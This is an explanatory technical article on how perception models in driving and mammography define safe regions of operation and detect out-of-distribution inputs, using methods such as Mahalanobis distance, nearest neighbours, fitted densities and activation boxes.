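# Safe regions of operation for learned perception: how driving and medical imaging systems can tell when they are outside them

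## What is a safe region of operation for a perception model?

A perception model is a program that turns raw sensor data into a statement about the world, such as that a pedestrian is crossing or that breast tissue is dense. Nearly all current perception models are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Because nobody writes their rules by hand, nobody specifies where those rules stop applying, and a network returns an answer for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data. A safe region of operation supplies the missing limit. It is the set of inputs for which a system treats its predictions as trustworthy. While the system runs, a monitor accepts or rejects each input or prediction. After a rejection, a fallback takes over; for example, the car slows down or a radiologist reads the scan unaided.

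The 2023 Honda CR-V uses a forward-facing camera to help it brake automatically for pedestrians. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, rated the system "advanced" at night in a test whose dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports later tests with different clothing. Under modest street lighting, the car slowed by 95% on average for a dummy dressed in white. It did not slow in any run, at any level of lighting, for a dummy in a reflective jacket or in black with reflective strips along the limbs and joints. It also failed to slow for a dummy in plain black on an unlit road when it used low beams, but street lighting helped in that case.

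Models that read mammograms can also do worse on images from outside the collection they were trained on. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) took 15 pretrained networks and trained each to grade breast density, using images from a collection at Emory University in the United States. Many of the networks scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on held-out Emory images. The average score fell by 0.092 on collections from elsewhere, some of which were made up of scanned film or contrast-enhanced images.

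Those scores are AUROC values, a common measure in this field. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random image with the property in question above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a monitor, the property is strangeness, so AUROC is the chance that it scores a random outside input as stranger than a random inside one. Because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank images, a system with a very high AUROC can still make a fair number of mistakes once someone sets a threshold.

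For some kinds of images, no performance score is available. Breast implants show up much whiter than tissue on a mammogram and can hide large parts of it, as *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes. *Image-Based Breast Implant Detection for Mammography Dataset Curation and Near-Real-Time Deployment* (Ishwar, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) states that developers of cancer-detection models do not report how the models perform on women with implants, and that American regulatory clearance does not require them to. A model may still work well on unusual images, so its performance on them has to be tested. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers 24,427 screening mammograms. The tool's sensitivity, the share of cancers it flagged, was 90.5% in women with earlier breast surgery, compared with 92.1% in women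 with neither surgery nor biopsy clips. The interval around the surgery figure is wide (71% to 97%), but the result does not suggest that sensitivity collapses in this group.

### From pixels to a point in feature space

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a network as a chain of functions, $f = f^L \circ f^{L-1} \circ \dots \circ f^1$, one for each layer. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces another list. It computes each new number by taking a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights fixed during training, and then applying a simple non-linear step, which in a very common design replaces negative sums with zero. The first list is the image's pixel values, and the last is the answer. A list from in between, usually the one just before the answer, is called the feature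 vector, and the space of all such lists is called feature space.

In the implant study, for instance, Mammo-CLIP, a network pretrained on mammograms and their written reports, converts each 224 by 224 pixel image into 512 numbers, which define a point in a 512-dimensional space. Ishwar and colleagues fitted a standard classifier that draws a boundary between two sets of points, and it separated implant images from others with an AUROC of 0.999. At the working threshold, it missed nearly 3% of implant images. If a clinic used the classifier to keep implant images from reaching a cancer-detection model, each missed image would be a missed exit, an input from outside the safe region that the monitor accepts.

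Feature space is an attractive place to draw a region because the network gets from the feature vector to its answer by a simple rule, so training has to arrange the points so that this rule can separate them. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most pixel values but moves the feature vector of a well-trained network only a little. But the arrangement also reflects things irrelevant to the answer. When Nguyen and colleagues plotted the feature vectors of American and Vietnamese mammograms from five networks, the points were still visibly grouped by collection in all five, including the networks that performed best on outside data. A mammogram's point may therefore lie far from the training points because of the hospital it came from, even when the network reads the image correctly.

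### What a held-out test establishes

The training distribution is the hypothetical source of the training images, and it gives every possible image some probability of appearing. Developers have only a sample from it. They train the model on part of the sample and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the held-out images are independent draws from the same source, the result is solid evidence of the model's average accuracy on that source. For example, if a model scores 95% on 1,000 held-out images, its true average accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of that score, with 95% confidence. Two views of the same breast are not independent draws, so the implant study kept each patient's images on one side of the split.

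The developers' figure is an average over one source. It does not show which images make up the failing 5% or how the model would perform on a different source. Choosing easier cases within one collection can also raise the score. *Robustness of Deep Networks for Mammography* describes models whose AUROC fell from 0.85 on a selected part of a public dataset to 0.7 on the whole dataset. The paper on *MammoDiff*, which detects anomalies in mammograms, calls its AUROC of 0.72 an optimistic estimate for any other centre because all the images came from one hospital and one vendor's machines.

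It is also unclear where a training distribution ends. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a network that classifies small photographs of animals and vehicles on increasingly brightened images. Accuracy was 0.937 on the original test images, then 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379 as the brightening factor rose from 2 to 4. The network is still right about four times in five at factor 2, so it is unclear whether those images should count as outside the distribution. Researchers mostly follow a convention that treats the test split supplied with the training data as in-distribution, and another dataset or a deliberately damaged copy as out-of-distribution (OOD). In a strict geometric sense, even ordinary test images lie outside the cloud of training images, so only the training images themselves are indisputably in-distribution.

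### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Inputs can depart from the training distribution in two ways that call for different treatment. Under covariate shift, the images look different or some kinds appear more often, but the correct label for each image stays the same, so $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. A driving model trained on daytime images faces covariate shift at night. So does a density classifier trained on images from one manufacturer's mammography machines and used on images from another's. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) deliberately creates this shift between manufacturers by training on some makers' images and testing on others'.

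Semantic shift occurs when the input contains a kind of object or disease that the training labels did not include. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with no label for dogs. A medical equivalent would be a chest X-ray classifier with labels for pneumonia and collapsed lung that is given an image that shows a tumour. Every answer the model can give is then wrong, whereas under covariate shift a right answer exists and the model may well find it.

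A model's own confidence is a poor warning that an input lies outside its safe region. Cheng and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability above 0.95. This happens partly because of the final layer, the softmax, which turns raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. These always add up to one across the ten digits, so the network can't assign any probability to "none of these", and the exponential exaggerates any lead one digit has over the others.

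Researchers use these terms quite differently. Ferreira and colleagues call the dog a "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for unusual members of familiar classes, such as pedestrians in winter coats for a detector trained on summer data. They would probably call the reflective strips semantic shift, but under the definitions above the strips are covariate shift, because the correct label was still "pedestrian".

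### Three domains that ought to coincide

Different professions define the boundary of a safe region differently. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three domains, using the example of a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

The operational design domain (ODD) consists of the stated conditions under which the designers intend the system to work. For the runway network, these include clear daylight, a fully visible runway with proper markings, and an aircraft inside an approach cone that extends three nautical miles out and four degrees to either side. The in-distribution domain contains inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The model scope is the set of inputs on which this particular model is acceptably accurate. Guérin and colleagues,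 who named it, write it as $\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$, where $f(x)$ is the model's output and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer. When an answer can be partly correct, someone also has to decide how close it must be to count as correct. Dario and colleagues accept a predicted box around a runway only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the total area the two boxes cover, while most applications require only 50%. A lower threshold would have given the same network a larger model scope.

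Each of these domains can include inputs that the others exclude. The public training set for the runway task holds 12,212 synthetic images, but Dario and colleagues found that only 64% fell inside the approach cone. An image taken from too far to the side was therefore outside the ODD but in-distribution for any network trained on the full set. The reverse would happen if a maker specified a cancer-detection model for all screening mammograms but trained it on a collection without implants. An image showing an implant would then be inside the ODD but outside the in-distribution domain.

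The brightened photographs show how the distribution and the model scope can differ. The network misclassifies one unaltered test image of a frog, which is as in-distribution as a new image can be. An image of a cat at the strongest brightening is out-of-distribution by any sensible definition, but the network still labels it correctly. A monitor that perfectly enforced the in-distribution domain would accept the misclassified frog and reject the correctly labeled cat. Rejecting the cat would be a false alarm, meaning the rejection of an input that the model would have handled correctly.

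The ODD and the model scope can each include conditions that the other excludes. The ODD of a night-time pedestrian system would surely include a person in a reflective jacket on a dark road, yet the CR-V did not brake. Conversely, a runway network might well find its runway through thin haze, which would then be in scope but outside an ODD that requires clear weather. Dario and colleagues draw the model scope entirely inside the ODD, because nobody should give the network images from outside it. They also draw the in-distribution domain inside the ODD, which became true of their own training data only after they deleted a third of it. Both are sensible rules for engineers to follow, but a network's actual scope and training data can extend beyond the ODD.

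A model scope belongs to a single model, whereas several products can share an ODD. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025), which describes the trials behind the IIHS report, recorded collisions in 84% of 55 runs with the CR-V and 2% of 53 runs with a Subaru Forester, with the same dummies, clothes and lighting. Newer cars differ as much. In the tests for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, a 2024 Honda Accord avoided the dummy in every daytime run but hit it in all five night runs when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing. A 2025 Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in every run. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

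(A rival sense of the term is in circulation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) counts an input as out of model scope when the internal features on which the prediction relies are absent, whether or not the prediction happens to be right. That is a possible test for the scope in the sense used here, not the same set.)

### Gaps in the data and gaps in the learning

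A failure inside the ODD can have more than one cause. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, University of York, 2025) helps distinguish these causes with a set of nested regions. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could encounter in the world. W contains C, the ODD, and C contains M, the part of the ODD that the model captures. M has holes, which are labelled B.

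Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside C, and no one promised that the detector would read it. A rare European sign falls in the margin between C and M because the training data contain too few images of it. A hole in M occurs where the network failed to learn a particular sign because the developers tuned the training settings for the best overall score, which reduced performance on that sign. More training images would fix the margin, but fixing a hole requires changing the model or how the developers train it.

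The difference also matters for monitoring. An input from the thin margin will often look unfamiliar, so comparing it with the training data may catch it, but an input from a hole may look entirely familiar. Hodge and colleagues call both out-of-distribution with respect to M, whereas Dario and colleagues would call many of the holes in-distribution errors. The second label seems more useful because it implies that a check for unfamiliarity will probably miss them. The York picture also leaves out the bright cat, the input that lies beyond the data but that the model still gets right.

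The two kinds of gap are harder to separate in practice than in the drawing. Whether twenty pictures of a sign are too few depends on the learner, and it may be impossible to tell from outside the car which kind of gap caused a failure. Kidd and Spivey do not know why two of their three vehicles failed on the reflective strips. The systems may have registered the strips as separate pieces rather than a human form, or the sensors may be inadequate (two of the three vehicles had radar as well as cameras). They also raise the possibility that standard test dummies encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for the dummy, which would make the test itself a source of thin data.

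### Why every declared region is a proxy

Of the three domains, the model scope is the one a driver or patient needs, but it is also the one nobody can observe while the system is working. An ordinary safety monitor can measure a quantity such as pressure or speed and compare it with a limit. For perception, as Cheng and colleagues point out, the corresponding quantity is whether an object is really there, which is what the network is meant to determine. Dario and colleagues call the definition of model scope "purely theoretical" because applying it requires the correct answer for every input.

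A perfect monitor, one that rejects exactly the inputs outside the network's scope (those it gets wrong), is at least as hard to build as perfect perception. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pedestrian is present, reversing the network's answer whenever the monitor rejects an input would produce a detector that never errs.

Before release, developers can sample the model scope by checking which labelled images the model gets right. Guérin and colleagues argue on these grounds that researchers should grade monitors by the model errors they catch, not by how well they spot images from foreign datasets. In operation, the correct answer becomes available late, through a biopsy or a collision, or never. The system therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a second sensor that disagrees, an object that vanishes between video frames, a violation of known physics, or an unusual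 pattern inside the network. Any safe region that a system declares, whether designers define it by weather conditions or by distances or boxes in feature space, approximates the model scope and will differ from it somewhere.

Developers have plenty of examples from inside the region, so they can count a detector's false alarms. They have no representative sample of everything outside it, and *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) concludes that a detector of strange inputs can therefore have no absolute detection rate, only a ranking against other detectors on chosen datasets. Detection rates are easier to estimate for simple checks. If half of all out-of-scope use of a German driving component happens abroad, and a position check catches 99% of that half, then the check catches at least 49.5% of the total. The one-half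 figure is itself a judgement, but one that people can debate.

### Earlier work

The same paper traces the statistical task, learning a boundary from examples of only one class, to work by Moya and Hush in 1996. Neural-network researchers in the 1990s knew the problem as novelty detection. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed estimating how densely the training data fill the neighbourhood of a new input, and distrusting the network's output where they are sparse. A year later Lionel Tarassenko and colleagues used the idea to look for disease in mammograms. They modelled normal tissue and treated whatever did not fit as a possible mass. Chemists came to the question separately, through models that predict a property such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. Regulators wanted to rely on such predictions in place of some animal tests, and in 2004 the member countries of the OECD agreed that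 a model for regulatory use should come with "a defined domain of applicability". Chemists commonly state the applicability domain as a permitted range for each molecular descriptor, or as a maximum distance from the training compounds.

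## How is a boundary drawn in feature space?

To teach a classifier to spot breast implants, developers can show it images with and without them. For most other surprises no such collection exists, so developers describe the features of the training images and reject new inputs that fit the description poorly. The descriptions vary a good deal, but the procedure is nearly always this one:

1. Pick a layer of the trained network.
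2. Run the training images through the network and store the feature vector that each one produces at that layer.
3. Fit a description to those vectors, such as an average and a spread, or a range for each feature.
4. For each new input, compute a score for how far its feature vector departs from the description.
5. Reject the input if the score exceeds a threshold, which developers set on a calibration set of held-out images from inside the region.

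*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives the usual rule for setting the threshold. Developers choose the share $\alpha$ of ordinary inputs they are willing to reject, sort the scores of $n$ ordinary inputs from smallest to largest, and take the score at position $n(1-\alpha)$. With 10,000 images and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is the 9,500th score. The images should be new to the monitor, because it fits its training images more closely than new ones. A threshold set on the training images would usually be too strict and reject more than the chosen share of ordinary inputs.

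Researchers mostly compare monitors at $\alpha = 0.05$ by their missed-exit rate, the share of outside images they accept. The 5% is only a convention, and it would cause frequent false alarms in a car. At ten camera frames a second, the monitor would reject an ordinary frame every two seconds on average.

### Distance to class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a score that is still a standard baseline. For each class $c$, they average the training feature vectors to get a mean $\hat\mu_c$. They then pool the spread of all the vectors around their own class means into one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the feature vector of an input $x$, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance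 to the nearest class mean:

$$D(x) = \min_c \, (\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c)$$

The inverse matrix gives less weight to distance in directions where the training features vary a lot. For example, if a single class has two features with mean $(0,0)$ and covariance $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, the points $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ both lie 4 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $4^2/4 = 4$ and $4^2/1 = 16$. If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of inside inputs have a squared distance below 5.99, so a monitor with that cut-off accepts the first point and rejects the second. The accepted region is an ellipse that extends 4.9 units from the mean along the first axis and 2.4 along the second.

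With more classes, the region becomes a set of such ellipsoids, one around each class mean, all with the same size and orientation. If two features usually rise and fall together, the ellipsoids tilt. A vector can then fall outside them even if each feature has a typical value, because the combination of values is unusual.

The method takes little compute to run. For 512 features the matrix has 262,144 entries, and developers invert it once, before release. *Igeood* (2022) notes that the matrix often has no exact inverse, in which case developers use an approximate substitute called the pseudo-inverse. *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same score to medical images.

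The cut-off of 5.99 depends on the Gaussian assumption. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality as a cautious alternative, since it holds for any distribution with a known mean and covariance. In two dimensions, it guarantees that at most a share $2/t$ of inputs score $t$ or more. Guaranteeing that 95% of inputs fall inside the boundary therefore takes a much higher cut-off of 40, and the monitor would then accept both points. Developers can avoid choosing between the two methods by using a calibration set to measure where the 95% mark falls.

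Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect Gaussian features. If the features in each class are Gaussian and all classes share one covariance, the correct class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax layer. But many softmax classifiers work well on features with other distributions, so good performance from a softmax classifier doesn't show that its features are Gaussian.

Müller and Hein (2025) show in *Mahalanobis++* how much the lengths of feature vectors can affect a monitor. They used networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection, and tested monitors on NINCO, a set of images from other categories. The monitor built on the features of SwinV2, a network with 87.1% accuracy, missed 58.2% of the outside images, while the monitor for a less accurate network (84.5%) missed 31.3%. SwinV2's monitor did worse because the network's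 feature vectors varied widely in length, both within classes and between them, whereas nearly all vectors in a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud have about the same length. Images with short vectors got low scores whether or not they belonged to the known categories, so plain black images, which barely activate a network, could pass as ordinary.

Their remedy is to divide every vector by its length before fitting and scoring. Over 44 ImageNet networks and five outside datasets, this cut the average missed-exit rate from 42.5% to 34.9%. It also spread the rejections of ordinary images somewhat more evenly across classes. With SwinV2, they came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634. This matters for safety because an overall rejection rate of 5% can hide a much higher rate for particular classes.

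Developers can also refine the score, but this may require outside data. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether the monitor rejected pictures of house numbers. The plain score caught 54.5% of them. This rose to 96.4% when they slightly changed each input in the direction that improves its score and used a weighted sum of scores from several layers. Developers usually learn the weights from a sample that includes outside images, but Lee and colleagues also report a way to tune the method without any.

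### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on their network's features and found that no class was Gaussian. Their method assumes no shape at all. It stores the training vectors themselves, each divided by its length, and scores a new vector $z^*$ by its distance to the $k$-th nearest of them:

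$$r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

The region consists of every point with at least $k$ training vectors within the threshold distance. It can be curved, contain holes, or consist of separate pieces. Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the first prevents a single unusual training image from bringing the points around it into the region. Sun and colleagues tried ten values of $k$ between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for a ten-class dataset and 200 for a hundred-class one.

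The monitor has to store the features of every training image and search them for each new input. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, storing 512 features per image takes about 100 megabytes at 32-bit precision. The search can be fast even for much larger datasets, since approximate search software can find neighbours among billions of stored images in milliseconds.

On the same CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-neighbour monitor missed 29.2% of outside images on average and the Mahalanobis monitor missed 37.9%, but which one did better depended on the type of image. For house numbers, the Mahalanobis monitor missed only 9.2% and the nearest-neighbour monitor 28.0%. For photographs of places, the Mahalanobis monitor missed 83.5% and the nearest-neighbour monitor 47.8%. Müller and Hein later found that Mahalanobis distance on length-normalised features did better than nearest neighbours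 on all 44 of their ImageNet networks. Neither family is better in general, because the result depends on the network and on the outside images, and developers can't know in advance which outside images will turn up.

### Fitted densities

Christopher Bishop's proposal of 1994, to distrust a network where training data are sparse, calls for an estimate of density. A single ellipsoid per class is a crude one. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested two finer ones on street scenes. The first is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of $K$ bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and covariance:

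$$p(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(v \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $v$ is a feature vector, and the weights $\pi_k$ add up to one. The clouds need not correspond to classes, so the method works without labels. Developers choose $K$ with a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra clouds.

The second is a normalizing flow, a neural network $g$ that learns to turn the cloud of training features into a standard Gaussian through a series of reversible steps. The density of a new vector then follows from where it lands:

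$$p(v) = \mathcal{N}(g(v) \mid 0, I) \cdot \lvert \det J_g(v) \rvert$$

The determinant corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $v$. To keep the determinant easy to compute, each step leaves half of the features unchanged and uses them to compute how to scale and shift the other half. A flow takes more work to train than the other methods, but it scores an image in one pass. For both models, the region is wherever the density exceeds a threshold, and it can have almost any shape.

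The extra flexibility sometimes helps. Keser and colleagues tested these methods on street scenes into which a generative model had painted foreign objects. With features from Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects described in text, a simple comparison with the average training vector missed 82% of the altered scenes, the mixture missed 58%, and the flow missed 2%. But in a test with real obstacles on the road and features from another network, CLIP, average similarity to the training images missed 24% and the flow missed 37%. The 2% was also the best result among many combinations of network and density model, and a developer with no outside images to test on could not have known which combination to choose.

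### Boxes and activation patterns

Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, start from a different requirement. They want the region to contain every training vector, whatever distribution the vectors follow. The simplest region of this kind is a box. For each neuron $i$ in the layer, developers record the smallest and largest values that occur in the training data and add a small margin $\delta$:

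$$[\, \min_x \phi_i(x) - \delta, \;\; \max_x \phi_i(x) + \delta \,]$$

The monitor rejects an input if any neuron's value falls outside its range. A box for 512 features takes 1,024 numbers to store, however many training images there are, and checking an input against it takes 1,024 comparisons.

A box is also a coarse fit, because it ignores how features combine. A box drawn tightly around the ellipse in the worked example would have corners at a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 12, twice the cut-off. With $d$ features the corners lie at $d$ times the cut-off, so in high dimensions the box includes a great deal of empty space.

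Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, reduce the empty space by grouping the training vectors of each class into clusters and drawing a box around each cluster. At run time the monitor checks only the boxes of the predicted class and accepts the prediction if one of them contains the vector. It never rejects an image that was used to build the boxes, but it can still raise false alarms by rejecting new images of familiar things, especially when training data are scarce. For German traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they enlarged the boxes by 10%. In an experiment with five known and five unknown handwritten digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms.

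They also tried balls and octagons. Balls fitted badly because a ball has the same radius in every direction, while neurons differ in their ranges. Octagons, which add diagonal limits for each pair of neurons, fitted more tightly but took 121 seconds, compared with 2 for boxes. When they used boxes on four layers and accepted an input only if it fell inside a box on all four, they caught more unknown digits and raised fewer false alarms than with octagons on one layer.

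Activation patterns, which Cheng and two colleagues introduced in 2018, keep even less information. For each neuron, the monitor records only whether the neuron's value is above zero (1) or not (0). The region is the set of all patterns that occurred in training. Each pattern covers one orthant, the many-dimensional version of a quadrant. An orthant has no outer limit, so a feature vector a thousand times longer than any in the training data passes if its pattern occurred in training.

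The method is too strict in another respect. Forty neurons allow about 1.1 trillion patterns, and 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 of them. Developers therefore usually accept a new pattern if it differs from a stored one in no more than a few positions. Cheng and colleagues stored the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that a monitor can check in time proportional to the number of neurons. The graph is hard to build, however. Henzinger and colleagues built one for a layer of 40 neurons but ran out of memory, at 8 gigabytes, for a layer of 84. A later version stores the patterns in plain arrays instead and uses a graphics processor to compare a new pattern with all of them at once.

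### Why some boxes leave out the network's mistakes

Henzinger and colleagues build their boxes only from training images that the network classifies correctly. Suppose a network labels a picture of a lorry as a car because its feature vector lies among those of cars. If developers assign that vector to its true class, the lorry box has to extend to the cars and cover all the space between. If they assign it to the predicted class, the monitor will accept the kind of mistake it should catch. Averages are less sensitive than boxes to such errors, because one stray vector among thousands hardly changes a mean.

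In their experiments, the monitor missed fewer unknown classes when it was fitted without the misclassified images. They don't regard this choice as crucial, and their networks classified 98% or 99% of the training images correctly, so there was little to leave out. The choice could matter more on a harder task. A monitor fitted to the whole training set approximates the in-distribution domain, whereas one fitted only to the correctly classified images comes closer to the model scope. It still doesn't match the model scope exactly, because the network can fail on a new input whose features lie among those of the correctly classified images.

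In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) draw boxes for both correct and incorrect behaviour, which lets developers analyse how well a layer separates the two. If the boxes overlap heavily, a boundary in that layer can't separate right predictions from wrong ones, and another layer may work better.

### Feature collapse and distance-preserving training

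None of these boundaries can detect a strange input that has the same features as an ordinary one. Researchers call this problem feature collapse. Ordinary training doesn't prevent it, because it rewards a network for separating the known classes and allows it to discard every other difference. *SAFE*, by Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, describes a detector trained on road scenes that labelled an aeroplane as a road vehicle. Their monitor missed the error, as it tends to when an object's features resemble those of a known class.

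A network would be safe from collapse if distances between feature vectors kept pace with distances between inputs. Wilson and colleagues state the condition as a two-sided bound that should hold for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$:

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart, which prevents collapse. The upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from moving the features far, which would cause false alarms.

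One way to get both bounds is to use residual layers, which add a learned correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$, and to limit how much $g$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. If $g$ stretches it by at most a factor $c < 1$, the distance between the layer's outputs is between $(1-c)$ and $(1+c)$ times the distance between its inputs. Spectral normalisation enforces this limit during training by rescaling each weight matrix so that the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector equals a chosen value.

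Two training methods from 2020 use this idea. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) combines spectral normalisation with an output layer whose uncertainty grows with a feature vector's distance from the training data. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) learns a centre for each class and measures how close an input is to the nearest one. During training, it penalises the network if small changes to the input change the output too little or too much.

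The lower bound gives less protection than the formula suggests. It shrinks with every layer, so at $c = 0.5$, ten layers guarantee only about a thousandth of the original distance. The bound also can't hold for all pairs of inputs once a network compresses them, because no continuous function can map the 50,176 pixel values of a 224 by 224 mammogram to 512 features without giving some different images the same features. Training also has to preserve the right distances, since a useful classifier must ignore some large pixel differences, such as a sideways shift, and keep others that look smaller. Distance-preserving training makes collapse less likely, but it can't rule out collapse for a given input.

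Spectral normalisation requires control over training, but many developers start from a network that someone else has trained. Wilson and colleagues point out that residual layers alone, without spectral normalisation, already make a network fairly sensitive to changes in its input. This suggests that developers could choose the right layers in an existing network, as Wilson and colleagues did for object detection.

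### From whole images to pixels and objects

Segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, produce a feature vector for each position on a grid laid over the image. A monitor can score each of these vectors to show which part of a street scene to distrust, which a single score for the whole scene can't do. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) describes a nearest-neighbour monitor that averages the distances from each position's vector to the $k$ closest vectors in a library from the training images. The averages form a map of how unusual each part of the scene is. Scoring every position takes far more computation than scoring the scene once. A grid of 100 by 200 positions and a library of 100,000 vectors would require two billion distances per frame.

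Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, did the same with Mahalanobis distance and tested it well beyond the training data. They took three published segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, which covers 19 classes such as road, person and car. For each class, they computed the mean and covariance of the network's 19 output values over up to a million correctly classified training pixels. They measured distance between these outputs rather than in a hidden layer. The monitor rejects a pixel if its output is too far from the mean for the predicted class.

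Under a hypothetical safety requirement, a network passed if the monitor could bring risk down to 15% while accepting at least half of the pixels. Risk was the share of the combined predicted and true areas where the two did not overlap. The table gives the share of pixels that the monitor could accept at 15% risk.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
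| Cityscapes, validation set | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, validation set (Karlsruhe) | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 (south-eastern Germany) | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

On new Cityscapes images, the monitor was close to ideal. The DeepLab network with MobileNet had a risk of about 20%, and rejecting fewer than 2% of the pixels reduced it to 15%. On the American images, the distance predicted errors poorly. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 or 0.89 on the Cityscapes validation set to between 0.61 and 0.73. With the best network on BDD100K, rejecting half the pixels would have cut the risk only from about 43% to 29%. For PSPNet, a stricter threshold raised the risk on several test sets because the monitor rejected correct pixels before wrong ones.

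Some of the drop occurs because A2D2 divides certain classes more finely than Cityscapes does, and because some BDD100K cameras don't face straight ahead. But in one respect the test conditions were more favorable than those in a car. To see how well the method could do at best, Henriksson and colleagues scaled the thresholds to the range of distances in each test image, which they describe as infeasible on the road.

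Object detectors draw a box around each object they find, and a monitor can score each box separately. In the SAFE method, Wilson and colleagues condense the part of the feature maps under each box into one vector. They use feature maps from only four layers, where a residual connection meets batch normalisation, a step that rescales values using averages from the training data. Strange inputs tend to produce unusually high values after that step. A small extra network learns to distinguish the vectors of ordinary training images from those of the same images with slight, deliberately disruptive noise added. The method therefore needs no real images from outside the safe region.

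When a detector trained on BDD100K was tested with other kinds of objects from the OpenImages collection, SAFE missed 16% of those objects, nearest neighbours missed 44.5% and Mahalanobis distance missed 60%. The choice of layers accounted for much of SAFE's advantage. With a detector trained on everyday photographs, the missed-exit rate was 20% using the four chosen layers, 27% using all 60 layers and 66% using random sets of 16 other layers.

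### Features from a second network

A monitor can use features from a different network than the one it monitors. Recent work often takes them from a foundation model, a large network trained on a very broad collection of images for no single task. Keser and colleagues compared four (CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO) and fitted densities to their features for the Cityscapes training images. Using a separate network is practical for carmakers, who may buy a perception network without access to its internals.

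The broader training seems to help most with unfamiliar objects. A flow on Grounding DINO features missed 2% of the scenes with painted-in objects, while a flow on features from the same type of network trained only on ImageNet missed 53%. The Grounding DINO monitor's results for weather were more uneven. It missed none of the scenes with dense artificial fog but 36% of those with light fog. It caught every scene with artificial raindrops on the lens but missed 35% of real rainy scenes without them.

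Keser and colleagues also tested whether the scores were related to errors. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, ran them on Indian street scenes, and kept only the quarter of the images that the monitor scored as most familiar. For one network, the average overlap rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. The scores are therefore somewhat related to errors, but a gain of about six points is modest for discarding three-quarters of the images.

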